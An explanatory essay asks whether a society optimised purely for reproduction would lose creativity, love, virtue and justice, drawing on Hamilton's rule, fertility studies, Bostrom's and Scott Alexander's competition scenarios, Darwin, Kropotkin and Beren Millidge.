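# Would a society optimised purely for reproduction lose creativity, love, virtue and justice?

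## The thought experiment and its terms

A society optimised purely for reproduction is a hypothetical society in which nothing counts except how many copies of its members' genes reach later generations. The question is whether such a society would discard creativity, love, virtue and justice as inefficient, or need them to keep up its numbers. This is a question of ethics, though much of the material for an answer comes from evolutionary biology. The closest full statement of it is in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether evolution, left to run, might keep producing complex, intelligent life while eliminating everything people care about.

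The thought experiment concerns a country of a few million people run on this principle. Farmers, builders and midwives keep their jobs, because children who starve or die of fever leave no descendants. Astronomers and historians lose theirs unless somebody can show that their work leads to more grandchildren. Couples marry according to their chances of having healthy children, and space births to produce the most grandchildren. Families feed grandparents only as long as their childcare is worth more than their food. The country keeps a lullaby that gets infants to sleep, but not a string quartet that takes four adults away from the fields and the nursery every evening. The courts still punish theft and murder, which cost families children, but they have no reason to hear the complaint of a childless old man without relatives. These are first guesses and may be wrong. Perhaps children whom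 nobody loves grow up unable to raise children of their own, or a country with such courts collapses within a generation.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

The standard measure of an individual's success at passing on genes is inclusive fitness, which is its genetic contribution to later generations, counting its own offspring and its effect on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the idea in the 1960s. Relatedness, written *r*, measures genetic similarity, and *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* gives its scale as running from 1 for oneself to 0 for a randomly chosen member of the population. A stranger has an *r* of 0 even though any two humans share nearly all their DNA, because *r* measures only the similarity above the population's average. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive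 fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, quote Hamilton's values for relatives in between: 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins.

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when *rB* > *C*, where *r* is the genetic relatedness between helper and recipient, *B* is the number of offspring the recipient gains, and *C* is the number the helper gives up.

A woman could have one more child, or she could spend the same years helping in her full sister's household so that three more of her sister's children grow up. Here *C* is 1, *B* is 3 and *r* between the sisters is 1/2, so *rB* is 1.5. This is more than *C*, so the rule favours helping. Counting gene copies gives the same result. Her own child would carry any given gene of hers with probability 1/2, and each nephew or niece with probability 1/4, so three of them would carry 3/4 of a copy on average,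 compared with 1/2 for her own child. Comparing 3 × 1/4 with a whole child would mix the two ways of counting and give the wrong answer. She would break even with two extra nephews or nieces. The rule would favour helping a half-sister only if more than four extra children grew up, and a cousin only if more than eight did. It would not favour helping a stranger, however many extra children grew up.

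If the woman's score includes the three children, her sister's score must leave them out. Hamilton's definition removes from each individual's total the effects of particular help or harm from others, which Wild and West explain as a way to count each child only once. If both sisters received full credit, helping would look more beneficial than it is. Help that everyone in the population receives at the average rate stays in the total, since it favours no one over anyone else.

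Biologists still disagree about how widely this accounting applies. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, agrees with critics that inclusive fitness makes sense as a property of an individual only if the effects of different helpers add up, so that each child can be credited to one helper. When two people's help works only in combination, there is no clear way to divide the credit. Birch also argues that the assumption holds approximately under weak selection, which Hamilton thought responsible for building complex adaptations. Critics and defenders of inclusive fitness both accept that relatedness affects the course of selection. The approximation is good enough for the thought experiment, because none of the arguments about love or justice depends on exact inclusive fitness scores.

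### What fitness leaves out

Fitness is a count of copies, not a measure of wellbeing, so a miserable woman with twelve grandchildren is fitter than a contented one with two. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, warns against replacing this count with success in the everyday sense, such as power, influence or beauty.

The goal isn't to maximise the number of births either, because a child who never has children adds nothing to later generations. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used Finnish parish registers to follow 437 women born between 1709 and 1815, with their 2,888 children and 6,470 grandchildren. Among landless families, births beyond about the seventh brought fewer and fewer extra grandchildren, since a smaller share of the children in large families lived to have children themselves. That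 share fell in large landowning families too, but the survivors had more children of their own, and the number of grandchildren gained from each extra birth held up. A planner trying to maximise descendants would therefore have been wrong to order landless families to have as many babies as possible.

In a rich modern country the two gaps look different. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, traced about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and all their descendants up to 2009. People from small families got better school marks, went to university more often and earned more, and most of these advantages reached their children and grandchildren. Having a small family did not give anyone more descendants in the long run. The number of children a person had strongly predicted long-term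 fitness, so in twentieth-century Sweden a count of births was close to a measure of that fitness, but prosperity was not. Both studies are observational, so other differences between large and small families may explain part of the pattern.

### Three readings

"Optimised for reproduction" can mean at least three things, and arguments about the thought experiment often slide from one to another.

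On the planner reading, an authority sets the goal and everyone lives under it, whether or not they share it. On the competition reading, nobody sets a goal. People differ in how much they devote to things other than reproduction, those who devote less leave more descendants, and over many generations their type takes over. Bostrom argues that fitness-maximisers (agents or types that give up anything that does not increase their reproduction) would prevail in this way even if they began as a minority. On the desire reading, people come to want descendants as an end in itself and arrange their lives around that.

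The readings can have different implications for the same good. Suppose that playing music wins a man a wife but adds nothing to the number of children born in the country, because she would otherwise have married someone else. A planner trying to maximise the country's descendants would ban music because it takes up time without adding children. Music would survive under competition, since musicians would leave more descendants than men who don't play. A man who wanted only descendants would play until he married and then stop.

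The readings also differ on relatedness. A planner who counts every member's descendants equally ignores *r*. If giving up one child lets a stranger have two more, the country gains a child, so the planner orders it. Selection among individuals favours such a sacrifice only if the helper or the helper's kin benefit in return. So the planned society might demand much impartial self-sacrifice, while the competitive one might breed people who care for their families and bargain with everyone else.

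Each version can also fail in a different way. A planner can misjudge what raises the birth rate, and subjects can evade the plan. When Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania suddenly banned abortion in the 1960s, births rose sharply, then fell back as couples found other ways to keep their families small. Competition involves no planning, so it cannot preserve a trait for its usefulness ten generations later. People who want descendants can respond to a new opportunity at once, while selection would take generations, but they can be wrong about what works.

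### Why present-day humans are not an instance

Natural selection has acted on human ancestors for as long as they have existed, and it produced people who compose music. But these people do not themselves pursue fitness, and they regularly give it up for other things they value, so the experiment has not already taken place.

In the thought experiment, a surgeon offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at the same job of finding safe places with plenty of food. The surgeon also adjusts your attractiveness so that you remain just as appealing to potential mates. A fitness-maximiser would accept. Most people would not, and hardly anyone would decide by estimating how many grandchildren they would have. An imagined refusal is weak evidence, since it may express only a sensible fear of brain surgery, and what people do in real clinics is better evidence.

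Bostrom points out that anyone who wanted as many offspring as possible should probably donate sperm or eggs as often as clinics allow. Other people would then pay for the upbringing. Yet only about 300 to 400 men a year have registered as new sperm donors in the United Kingdom over the last decade, according to *Fertility treatment 2024 trends and figures* from the HFEA, which regulates British fertility clinics. In 2024, 57% of new sperm donors came through imports from overseas sperm banks, and there were about 1,570 new egg donors.

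Rules explain some of this. British clinics may pay donors no more than reasonable expenses, and HFEA's *Trends in egg, sperm and embryo donation 2020* (2022) gives the limit as ten families per donor. But ten families means at least ten children, several times what most people have, so a population of fitness-maximisers would be eager to donate. The HFEA also concludes that donors act largely from altruism, which suggests that even they are mostly not trying to multiply their genes.

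Contraception provides similar evidence on a far larger scale. UN DESA (2025), the United Nations' department for economic and social affairs, estimates that 871 million people used modern methods in 2024, up from 552 million in 1994. The average woman now has 2.2 children, and more than two thirds of the world's people live in countries where the figure is below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population steady. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, a news report on a 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, says that global fertility this year may be no higher than 2.19, just below the global replacement level of about 2.20 that they estimate.

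People who use contraception are not necessarily neglecting fitness. The landless Finnish mothers might have lost little by stopping at seven children, and some evolutionary theorists have proposed that small families are a long-range strategy, in which fewer and richer children eventually leave more descendants. Goodman and colleagues tested that proposal directly with the Swedish data and found that children from smaller families were richer but did not leave more descendants.

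The usual explanation is that natural selection never gave people the goal of maximising reproduction. Nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, as the essay *Thou Art Godshatter* points out, and sex is pleasant whether or not conception is possible. People inherited a liking for sex, food, status and their own children, which reliably led to descendants in the conditions where it evolved. Modern contraception has since separated sex from reproduction. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists this mismatch, called "adaptive lag", among the evolutionary hypotheses about small families.

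Bostrom calls the present condition an "evolutionary disequilibrium", because human dispositions do not maximise fitness in the surroundings people now live in. The term implies that the condition is temporary. If technology and society froze as they are, he expects that people would evolve towards fitness again, perhaps through a direct desire for reproductive success or an instinctive aversion to birth control. Cultural change might produce this result faster than genetic change. His example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect who oppose all birth control and whose women had nine children on average in the data he cites. They see a large family as a sign of divine blessing, not as a way to maximise fitness. But the competition reading applies whatever people's motives are, as long as some ways of living leave more descendants than others and children take after their parents.

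The evidence about donors and contraception therefore counts against the desire reading only as a description of the present. It shows that people today do not want fitness above all else, but it cannot show that their descendants will be like them.

### The goods, and three answers about them

Creativity, love, virtue and justice are examples from a longer list. Bostrom's list includes humour, games, dancing, friendship, philosophy, scientific discovery, and food and drink, all of which people enjoy for their own sake. Here, "the goods" means all such things.

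A thing has intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having as a means to something else. A vaccine has only instrumental value. Bostrom suggests the same is true of companies and states, which most people think are worth keeping only as long as they serve someone's needs. Many of the goods have both kinds of value. A father's love leads him to feed and protect his daughter, but most people would think it worth having even if a machine could do those things equally well.

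A society optimised for reproduction takes account only of instrumental value. A good may therefore vanish, as the quartet did, or only its useful part may survive, as when adults who feel nothing for children still feed them on time. But a good that the society keeps purely as a means may still be worth having for its own sake. For example, the daughter is loved no less if the society keeps love only because it raises the birth rate.

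There are three main answers to the question. One is that creativity, love, virtue and justice would be lost, because a stricter planner or rival society could use the resources devoted to them to produce more descendants. Another is that they would largely survive, because human beings cannot find partners, bring up children or live together in large numbers without them. The third is that they should not be contrasted with reproduction at all, because reproduction is itself the measure of good and anything given up to produce more descendants had no other value.

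## The case that the goods would be lost

Bostrom raises two objections to what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that the future will be better than the present. The name recalls Dr Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. The past might suggest that the view is right, since evolution has led from single cells to creatures that write symphonies, and in the last few centuries people have become richer, longer-lived and better informed. Someone who holds this view may not worry about a society optimised for reproduction, because competition to reproduce gave rise to love and music.

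The progress so far may have been luck. Suppose that life begins on a thousand planets and dies out on 999 of them before it produces intelligent beings. The people on the remaining planet look back on billions of years of progress. If life had instead succeeded on all thousand planets, the people on each would look back on the same kind of record, so nobody can tell from the record which case is true. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence comes only from places where somebody exists to collect it. Bostrom concludes that the long history of success does not support the idea that progress was inevitable, although he allows that a much closer study of its details might.

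His other objection, on which he builds the rest of his case, is that a trend can end even if it was inevitable until now. He sets aside sudden catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts, and futures in which life becomes simpler, because he worries that the goods could disappear even while life grows more complex.

Bostrom argues for agnosticism about whether evolution leads to this outcome by default, because he sees no strong reason to think so either way. His scenarios only have to be plausible enough to undermine confidence in progress, so his argument is hard to refute but gives no probability that the goods would be lost.

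### Two scenarios

Bostrom calls his first scenario the Mindless Outsourcers. It depends on uploading, a hypothetical technology that would scan a human brain in enough detail to run the same mind on a computer. Some people upload themselves and make many copies. Engineers then learn to separate single abilities, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect modules taken from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard are compatible with more modules and are more productive, so the standard spreads.

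In Bostrom's scenario, uploaded minds start hiring specialised modules for things they used to do themselves, first arithmetic, then putting their thoughts into words, then running their personal lives. Some uploads would rather keep these abilities, much as some people like to knit their own clothes, but they are less efficient and gradually lose ground. In the end, assemblies of modules do all the work, and perhaps none of them is conscious. Such a society could have enormous wealth and nobody to enjoy it, and Bostrom says it would in a sense be uninhabited. He does not object to machines replacing human bodies, since he thinks a conscious mind on silicon would matter as much as one made of neurons.

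He also points out a weakness in the scenario. A language module might have to fit the arithmetic module so closely that the most efficient assembly would be about as large and varied as a human mind. But human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. Once modules can be copied at will and can exchange large amounts of data, the best design could be very different. It is also unclear whether the assemblies would lack consciousness, and Bostrom only supposes that they might.

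The other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, doesn't require modules, and its workers would be conscious, but their lives would contain little worth having. People enjoy jokes, games and friendship because liking them was adaptive in the past, and it may stop being adaptive. The fittest way to live may be endless repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. This is closer to the country in the thought experiment, where a couple might work every waking hour to feed one more child and raise that child to do the same.

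### Why scarcity might return

Today most families can spend an evening at a concert without having fewer children as a result. The scenarios become more threatening when resources are so scarce that small savings determine who can reproduce. Bostrom argues that present abundance may be temporary, because average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population.

The economist Thomas Malthus (1766–1834) argued that higher wages would lead workers to have more surviving children, whose numbers would push wages down again. The last two centuries seem to have proved him wrong. Bostrom thinks this is because most people don't want as many children as they could support, and because human reproduction is slow. A couple can have at most about one birth a year, and the child can't reproduce for about fifteen years. If these limits disappeared, he expects the population to return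 to the Malthusian condition, in which it grows until the average member has only enough to survive and reproduce.

Natural selection or cultural change could remove the reluctance to have children. Suppose every couple raised six children who had families of their own. The population would triple each generation and be about 59,000 times larger after ten generations, or 280 years. An economy that grew by 3% a year over the same period would be only about 3,900 times larger, so average income would fall to a fifteenth of its starting level.

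Uploading could also remove the biological limit, since a copy is an adult from the start. If a single upload's numbers doubled every week, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion copies after a year, given enough computers to run them. A welfare programme that guaranteed each copy an income would soon go bankrupt. Bostrom adds that settling space at the speed of light would not solve the problem, because reachable resources would grow only as a power of time, while an unrestricted population can grow exponentially.

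Economic growth might also slow by itself. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a podcast interview, Assadi, a researcher, argues that the laws of nature probably limit how good methods of growing food or performing a calculation can get. As methods approach that limit, further improvements must become smaller. If the population kept growing, people would eventually return to subsistence. Assadi is less sure that the population would keep growing. Very fertile groups such as the Amish may come to make up most of it, but he recommends a paper that disputes this reasoning, and he considers the question open. Digital minds differ because a few could copy themselves without anyone else's agreement.

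The spread of farming may be a precedent. Assadi describes a popular account in which farmers got more calories than hunter-gatherers from the same amount of land, so their numbers grew faster and they could drive the hunter-gatherers out. Yet farming brought more infectious disease, slavery and a life further from nature. Probably nobody set out to cover the world with farms. Assadi admits there are no memoirs from the period to show what people wanted, but finds the account plausible. If it is right, competition can eliminate a better way of life without anyone choosing that result. But farming peoples still loved their children and made music, so the precedent does not show that competition eliminates love or creativity.

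### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom contrasts the fitness-maximisers with eudaemonic agents, who remain conscious and spend some of their resources on activities worthwhile in themselves. He distinguishes two ways the fitness-maximisers could outcompete them. The fitness-maximisers could gradually take over their resources until no eudaemonic agents were left. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth kept shrinking.

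He doubts that a small minority could protect its property for ever against much more powerful neighbours. Even if it could, he would call the outcome a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would have used up land, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. This second judgement depends on the ethical view that it matters how much good the future contains. Someone who cares only that existing people and their descendants live well may see no disaster in a secure community of musicians surrounded by a vast population of joyless workers, as long as the workers are not miserable.

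### One sacrifice after another

Bostrom begins with agents who are willing to give up everything. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a more gradual version of the argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is the god to whom ancient worshippers supposedly burned their children in return for victory in war. Alexander uses the name for any competition that leads people to give up what they love for an advantage.

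In one of his examples, a few rats arrive on an island with more food than they can eat. They lounge about and make art. Within a few generations there are ten thousand rats, as many as the island can feed, and some of each new generation must starve. One sect gives up art and spends the time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die, so it grows until no artists remain. Any sect that tries to bring art back dies out.

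The advantage lasts only while other rats are still making art. Once they have all stopped, each is about as likely to starve as before, and the art is gone. To get ahead after that, a sect must give up something else, such as its restraint about eating the last of the nuts or its unwillingness to eat other rats. Alexander expects this to continue until the competitors have given up every value they can trade for an advantage. Nobody has to intend this result, and each sacrifice can be small.

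Alexander also asks why human life has not already reached that point, and finds four reasons:

- Spare resources let people waste some of what they have. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it have plenty to eat until their numbers catch up with the supply.
- Bodies have physical limits. A slave owner who gives his slaves no food or sleep gets less work out of them.
- Some competitors win by giving people what they want. A coffee plantation must produce coffee that customers will drink and offer wages that workers will accept.
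- People can coordinate. Governments, schools and even groups of friends can punish those who gain an advantage by cheating.

He thinks technology could weaken all four. The plantation could use a pesticide that makes its customers ill without them knowing why, or replace its workers with robots, so that its profits no longer depend on treating workers well. Minds that can copy themselves would quickly use up any spare resources. He borrows the economist Robin Hanson's phrase "dream time" for the present period of plenty, though Hanson does not share his horror at what may follow.

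Alexander's real examples support the mechanism he describes better than the outcome he predicts. Countries maintain armies that they would not need if their neighbours disarmed, and companies cut wages to match their rivals. But no country has won an arms race by giving up music or parental love. His conclusion also covers only the values that competitors can trade for an advantage. In his rat example, a sect that stopped feeding its young would save food but would not grow.

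### Why spare resources protect values

When food is plentiful, a rat can spend its evenings on art and still survive. Alexander's later essay *Studies On Slack* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) examines this freedom from competitive pressure, which he calls slack. He imagines a planet of eyeless animals. An eye has three parts, which must evolve in order, and it is useless until all three are present. Each part requires an animal to eat 1% more food.

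If competition is so intense that the least fit animal always dies, an animal with only the first part of an eye will die, so the species will never evolve eyes, even though an animal with a complete eye would easily beat all the others. If competition is weaker and luck matters more, some animals with one part will live long enough to have descendants with two, and eventually three. With no competition, a few animals might acquire eyes by chance, but eyes would not spread. Alexander concludes that evolution finds the best designs fastest when the level of competition is somewhere between these extremes.

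A planner who wanted as many descendants as possible would therefore leave people some slack. Alexander's human example is a researcher whose job comes up for review every year. She will write five fashionable, soon-forgotten papers rather than begin a difficult three-part project, because she would be only halfway through the first part at the review. Tenure makes the difficult project possible. For the same reason, the planner in the imagined country might give some of the dismissed astronomers their jobs back.

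However, this argument applies only to activities that may later increase reproduction. A planner has no reason to leave slack for a string quartet that will never lead to more descendants. The quartet might benefit from slack meant for other people, but the planner would cut the quartet first when resources ran short.

Individuals under competition also cannot create slack for themselves. Alexander imagines a planet where a solar flare kills every unshielded animal once in an eon, and where growing a shield requires 1% more food. Between flares, the unshielded animals do better and replace the shielded ones. Then the flare kills nearly all the animals. Keeping the shields would benefit the species, but selection cannot favour a trait because of a future event. Alexander thinks the problem is easier to solve when groups compete with one another and each can set rules for its members, as universities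 do when they grant tenure. Otherwise, slack lasts only as long as there happens to be plenty for everyone.

### A population with two types

How quickly would a good disappear if it reduced reproduction? Suppose that eudaemonic agents make up 99% of a population and fitness-maximisers 1%. Everyone marries within their own type, and all children take after their parents. The eudaemonic agents devote some of their time and food to music, friendship and helping strangers, so they leave 10% fewer surviving offspring per generation.

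At the start there are 99 eudaemonic agents for every fitness-maximiser. This ratio shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each generation, so after *n* generations it is 99 × 0.9ⁿ. The two types are equally common when the ratio reaches 1, which happens at *n* = ln 99 / −ln 0.9, or about 44 generations. If eudaemonic agents have only 1% fewer offspring than fitness-maximisers, the factor is 0.99 and the two types become equally common after about 457 generations.

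| Generations | Eudaemonic share, 10% cost | Eudaemonic share, 1% cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 20 | 92% | 98.8% |
| 44 | 49% | 98.5% |
| 87 | 1% | 97.6% |
| 457 | practically 0% | 50% |

The change is slow at first. With a 10% reproductive disadvantage, more than nine in ten agents are still eudaemonic after 20 generations, but only 1% are after another 67. If a generation lasts 25 years, the eudaemonic share falls to half in about 1,100 years with a 10% disadvantage and in about 11,400 years with a 1% disadvantage, roughly as long as people have been farming. Uploads that copied themselves once a week could go through the 44 generations needed in the 10% case in less than a year.

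People might also give up the goods before selection had time to act. Bostrom suggests that states or other powers could cut back on worthwhile activities if they foresaw defeat by more single-minded rivals.

The same figures can lead to either of Bostrom's outcomes. Suppose that fitness-maximising couples raise 2.4 surviving children on average and eudaemonic couples raise 2.16, so both types grow. After 44 generations the eudaemonic agents are only half of the population, but their number has grown about thirtyfold. But if food limits the whole population to a million, their number must fall. By about the 175th generation only one would be left on average, so they would probably die out around then.

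### What the example assumes

This result depends on three premises: children inherit the trait, nothing offsets its cost, and the trait has a net cost to begin with.

In the example, inheritance is perfect. Suppose instead that 5% of the fitness-maximisers' children grow up to be eudaemonic in each generation, while none of the eudaemonic agents' children change. The population then settles at half of each type. If 10% or more of the fitness-maximisers' children change, their parents' reproductive advantage does not make up for the losses, and the fitness-maximisers disappear. If eudaemonic agents' children became fitness-maximisers instead, the goods would disappear sooner than in the example.

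Alexander discusses a real case, the Quiverfull movement of Christians who believe that God wants them to have as many children as possible. Its writers calculate that if 2% of the population had eight children per family while everyone else had two, that group would be half of the population within three generations. But they admit that 80% of children from very religious families leave the church as adults, although they expect their own movement to do better. If it did no better, an average of only 1.6 of each family's eight children would stay, fewer than the two in an ordinary family, and the movement would need converts just to maintain its numbers.

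A reproductive disadvantage also doesn't change the balance between the types if something else cancels it. If the country taxed fitness-maximisers so heavily that they too left 10% fewer offspring, there would still be 99 eudaemonic agents for each of them after a thousand generations. Bostrom's own remedies rely on changes of this kind. The disadvantage could also shrink as the eudaemonic type became rarer. For example, the last few musicians in a district might be in such demand at weddings that they could afford as many children as anyone else, and their numbers would stop falling.

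The premise that the goods reduce reproduction overall is the hardest to check, because both writers assume it in their examples. Bostrom stipulates that his eudaemonic agents are less efficient, and art never helps Alexander's rats find food or a mate. The goods do take time and energy, but a good reduces reproduction overall only if people who have it end up with fewer surviving offspring once its benefits are counted.

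Suppose that playing music takes so much time that musicians raise 10% fewer children, but also brings them better partners or more help from their neighbours, which raises their number of surviving children by 12%. Musicians would then have 0.9 × 1.12, or 1.008, times as many children as other people, and would gradually become more common. They would break even with a gain of about 11%. Bostrom considers whether art might survive as a costly signal, a display that is hard to fake because only those with the advertised quality can produce it, but he doubts that future agents would need such displays.

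What a competitor can safely give up also depends on how it wins. *Moloch*, an essay that responds to Alexander, illustrates this with election campaigns. If a candidate can win on appearance alone, substance is a waste of effort. If winning takes a minimum of each, a candidate who drops either one loses. Reproduction might be like the first kind of election, where enough food and births would make up for the lack of anything else. Opponents of Bostrom and Alexander think it is more like the second, and that people who gave up creativity, love, virtue and justice would leave fewer descendants.

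## The case that reproduction needs these goods

If these opponents are right, the thought experiment misdescribes selection. They argue that play, friendship and fairness evolved because people who had them raised more children, so a planner who wanted descendants would keep much of what the imagined country discarded. The argument goes back to Charles Darwin.

### Darwin on the moral sense

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871, revised 1874), argued that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and young, would acquire a conscience once it became about as intelligent as a human being. Such animals already enjoy each other's company, feel some sympathy and help one another, though only within their own group. Intelligence then lets them remember what they have done. Hunger and anger fade once satisfied and are hard to recall, but the wish for company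 and approval never goes away. A man who steals food because he is starving will later remember the hunger only faintly, but he will still care what his neighbours think of thieves, so he feels remorse. Language then allows the community to tell each member how to behave, and habit makes it easier to obey.

Swallows have the instincts but not the memory. Some fly south in late autumn and leave their last brood to die. Darwin thought a swallow with a human mind would arrive in agony, unable to stop picturing its chicks in the cold.

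Darwin attributed the social instincts mainly to natural selection. He wrote that communities with the most sympathetic members would "flourish best, and rear the greatest number of offspring". But in an early notebook, which the Darwin Correspondence Project quotes, he had described social animals that defend others at their own expense. He doubted that selection among the members of one tribe could make virtue more common, because the bravest people die in larger numbers than the rest, and a man who would rather die than betray his comrades often leaves no children to inherit his character.

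Darwin suggested several ways round this problem. People learn that those who help others are usually helped in return, and what begins as a "low motive" can become a habit of kindness. They also crave praise and dread blame, so a man with no deep instinct for self-sacrifice may still risk his life for glory, and his example may do his tribe more good than any children he could have had. And even if virtue gives a man no advantage over his neighbours, a tribe full of loyal and brave people will defeat a tribe of selfish ones. This last idea is group selection, and biologists still disagree about how much it can explain. Darwin also believed that habits practised for generations tend to become hereditary, but modern genetics has not supported this.

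Darwin thought selection could produce a morality very different from ours. If people lived under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. These women would have a conscience, and would presumably feel guilty if they let a brother live. So a society devoted to reproduction might well have a moral sense that approved of things most people today find horrifying.

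Darwin believed that care for the helpless harmed the population by allowing weaker people to have children, and he described such care as mainly "an incidental result" of sympathy. He still opposed neglecting the helpless, because people could not suppress their sympathy without damaging "the noblest part of our nature", and because the harm of neglect would be certain and its benefit doubtful. The courts of the imagined country face a similar choice when a childless old man brings a complaint, since hearing him would not lead to more births. But if Darwin is right, judges who can ignore the man without discomfort may have lost some of the sympathy that leads them to protect anyone else.

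### Kropotkin on mutual aid

In *Mutual Aid* (1902), the Russian geographer and anarchist Peter Kropotkin gave cooperation a larger part in evolution than Darwin had. As a young man he had travelled through eastern Siberia and northern Manchuria, where he looked for the bitter struggle between members of the same species that most of Darwin's followers described, but hardly ever found it. Blizzards, late frosts and floods killed so many animals that the region was underpopulated. Where animals were plentiful, they cooperated. He once saw tens of thousands of deer gather from a huge territory, ahead of the snow, to cross the Amur at its narrowest point.

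Kropotkin concluded that the fittest animals are those that support one another, because they are safer from enemies, often find food more easily, and live long enough to gain experience. He was answering the biologist T. H. Huxley, who had compared the animal world to a gladiators' show, but he also rejected Rousseau's view that nature is full of love and peace.

Kropotkin thought that an instinct of solidarity, rather than love, holds societies together. It leads a man to grab a bucket and run to help when a neighbour's house catches fire, even if he doesn't know the neighbour. He thought society also rests on a sense of justice that leads people to treat the rights of others as equal to their own, and that higher moral feelings develop on that foundation. He connected mutual aid with creativity as well. He considered the times of the ancient Greek cities and the free medieval cities the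 two greatest periods in history, and in those cities clans and guilds supported their members while leaving them plenty of room for initiative. This is weak evidence, since he chose the cases himself and those cities differed from other places in many other ways.

His evidence from ants has a different problem. An ant with a full crop feeds any hungry nestmate that begs, and the others treat one that refuses as an enemy. But nestmates are usually close relatives, so Hamilton's rule already predicts generosity among them, and ants from different nests fight wars. Kropotkin also tended to explain mutual aid by its benefit to the species, but selection cannot preserve a costly trait merely because the species will need it, as Alexander's example of the solar flares illustrates.

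Kropotkin acknowledged that readers might find his account too favourable. He focused on cooperation because other writers had emphasised struggle, and he saw no way to measure which mattered more.

The main gap in Kropotkin's case, for this thought experiment, is scarcity. Much of the cooperation that impressed him took place where harsh weather kept populations small. When animals did have to struggle for food, the survivors were so weak that he thought such periods could bring no progress. Bostrom fears a Malthusian future in which that struggle never ends, and Kropotkin offers little reassurance.

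### Millidge on intense competition

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people owe their values to scarcity and competition. He disputes Alexander's nearly opposite prediction that Malthusian pressure turns competitors into identical maximisers with no other values. In a December 2025 keynote in San Diego, he asked whether human values could survive among many competing AI systems, and answered largely with an argument about evolution in general.

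Plankton already live under such pressure, and the sea contains a great variety of them. Alexander's reasoning might suggest that a single super-plankton would displace the rest, since they float in much the same water and depend on the same sunlight. Millidge gives several reasons why this does not happen. An organism that is already good at something gains less and less from getting better at it. An animal that uses more of its limited energy for speed has less for armour or eggs, so species specialise. Each species also creates niches for others, such as the parasites that live on it.

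He relies most on frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. As one type spreads, others gain more from learning to resist or exploit it, and its advantage shrinks. In the earlier calculation, the eudaemonic agents dwindled because their rivals' advantage never changed. Suppose instead that when fitness-maximisers are very rare, they leave 10% more children than eudaemonic agents, but that this advantage falls steadily as they spread, perhaps because people learn to recognise them and refuse to trade with them. When they make up nearly the whole population, it has become a 10% disadvantage. The two types then do equally well when each makes up half of the population, and the mixture stays there.

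Millidge grants that plankton presumably have no values. Variety alone therefore doesn't answer Bostrom's fear that the goods could vanish even while life becomes more complex, since unconscious modules could also come in many kinds.

So Millidge also needs to argue that competitors would have something like human values. He points out that humans emerged from stringent competition, so any theory in which such competition destroys all values must be wrong somewhere. Competition rewards cooperation because a group that works together is far stronger than individuals who fight each other. Friends help each other through bad times. Play and curiosity lead animals to try things they would otherwise avoid, and so to learn. Anger moves people to punish cheats. Millidge even defends envy, because it discourages differences in power so great that the strongest can ignore everyone else. He thinks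 many other mammals have versions of these drives.

Justice, duty and charity are more abstract. Nobody is born knowing them, so each generation has to teach them to the next, and in doing so turns the rules that made cooperation work into simpler, more general principles. "Do not steal" sums up many situations in which theft would provoke retaliation. After enough generations, people arrive at ideas as abstract as Kant's ethics. Such principles can also give a society an advantage. Millidge's example is liberalism, which allowed people with different beliefs to work together. He says liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

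He also disagrees with Alexander about slack. He expects creatures without competitive pressure to drift into strange habits that nobody would value, because most ways of departing from what works are bad. In Alexander's example, well-fed rats take up art instead.

### Millidge's six conditions

Cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, and Millidge lists six. In the table, "defection" means taking the benefits of cooperation without doing one's share, and an interaction is "positive-sum" if everyone involved can gain from it.

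| Condition | How it supports human values | What Millidge expects without it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Alliances can restrain any one member | The most powerful agent gains less from cooperating and may dictate to the rest |
| Positive-sum interaction | Both sides gain from trade | Cooperation loses its value |
| Defection that others must police | People need honesty, anger and fairness to keep cheats in check | Cooperation flourishes, but many human values disappear |
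| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Agents do best by defecting every time |
| Communication | Agents can negotiate | Large-scale cooperation and shared values become difficult |
| Limited computation | Agents rely on general rules such as "do not steal" | Agents calculate when to cooperate, and have no values in the moral philosopher's sense |

Agents need only be roughly equal, because even the strongest can lose to an alliance of the rest. Positive-sum interaction depends partly on how varied the agents' wants are. An AI system that cared only about paper clips and another that cared only about staplers would have much less to trade than two humans, who want many different things at different times.

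If power, mutual gains, memory or communication fail, cooperation suffers. Under the other two failures, cooperation could continue and even improve while the values disappeared. Suppose the people of a village could read each other's thoughts. Nobody could cheat, so parents would have no practical reason to teach honesty. The village might raise more children than its neighbours but have less virtue. Millidge thinks such a change might be for the best, since a world without deception would be a kind of utopia.

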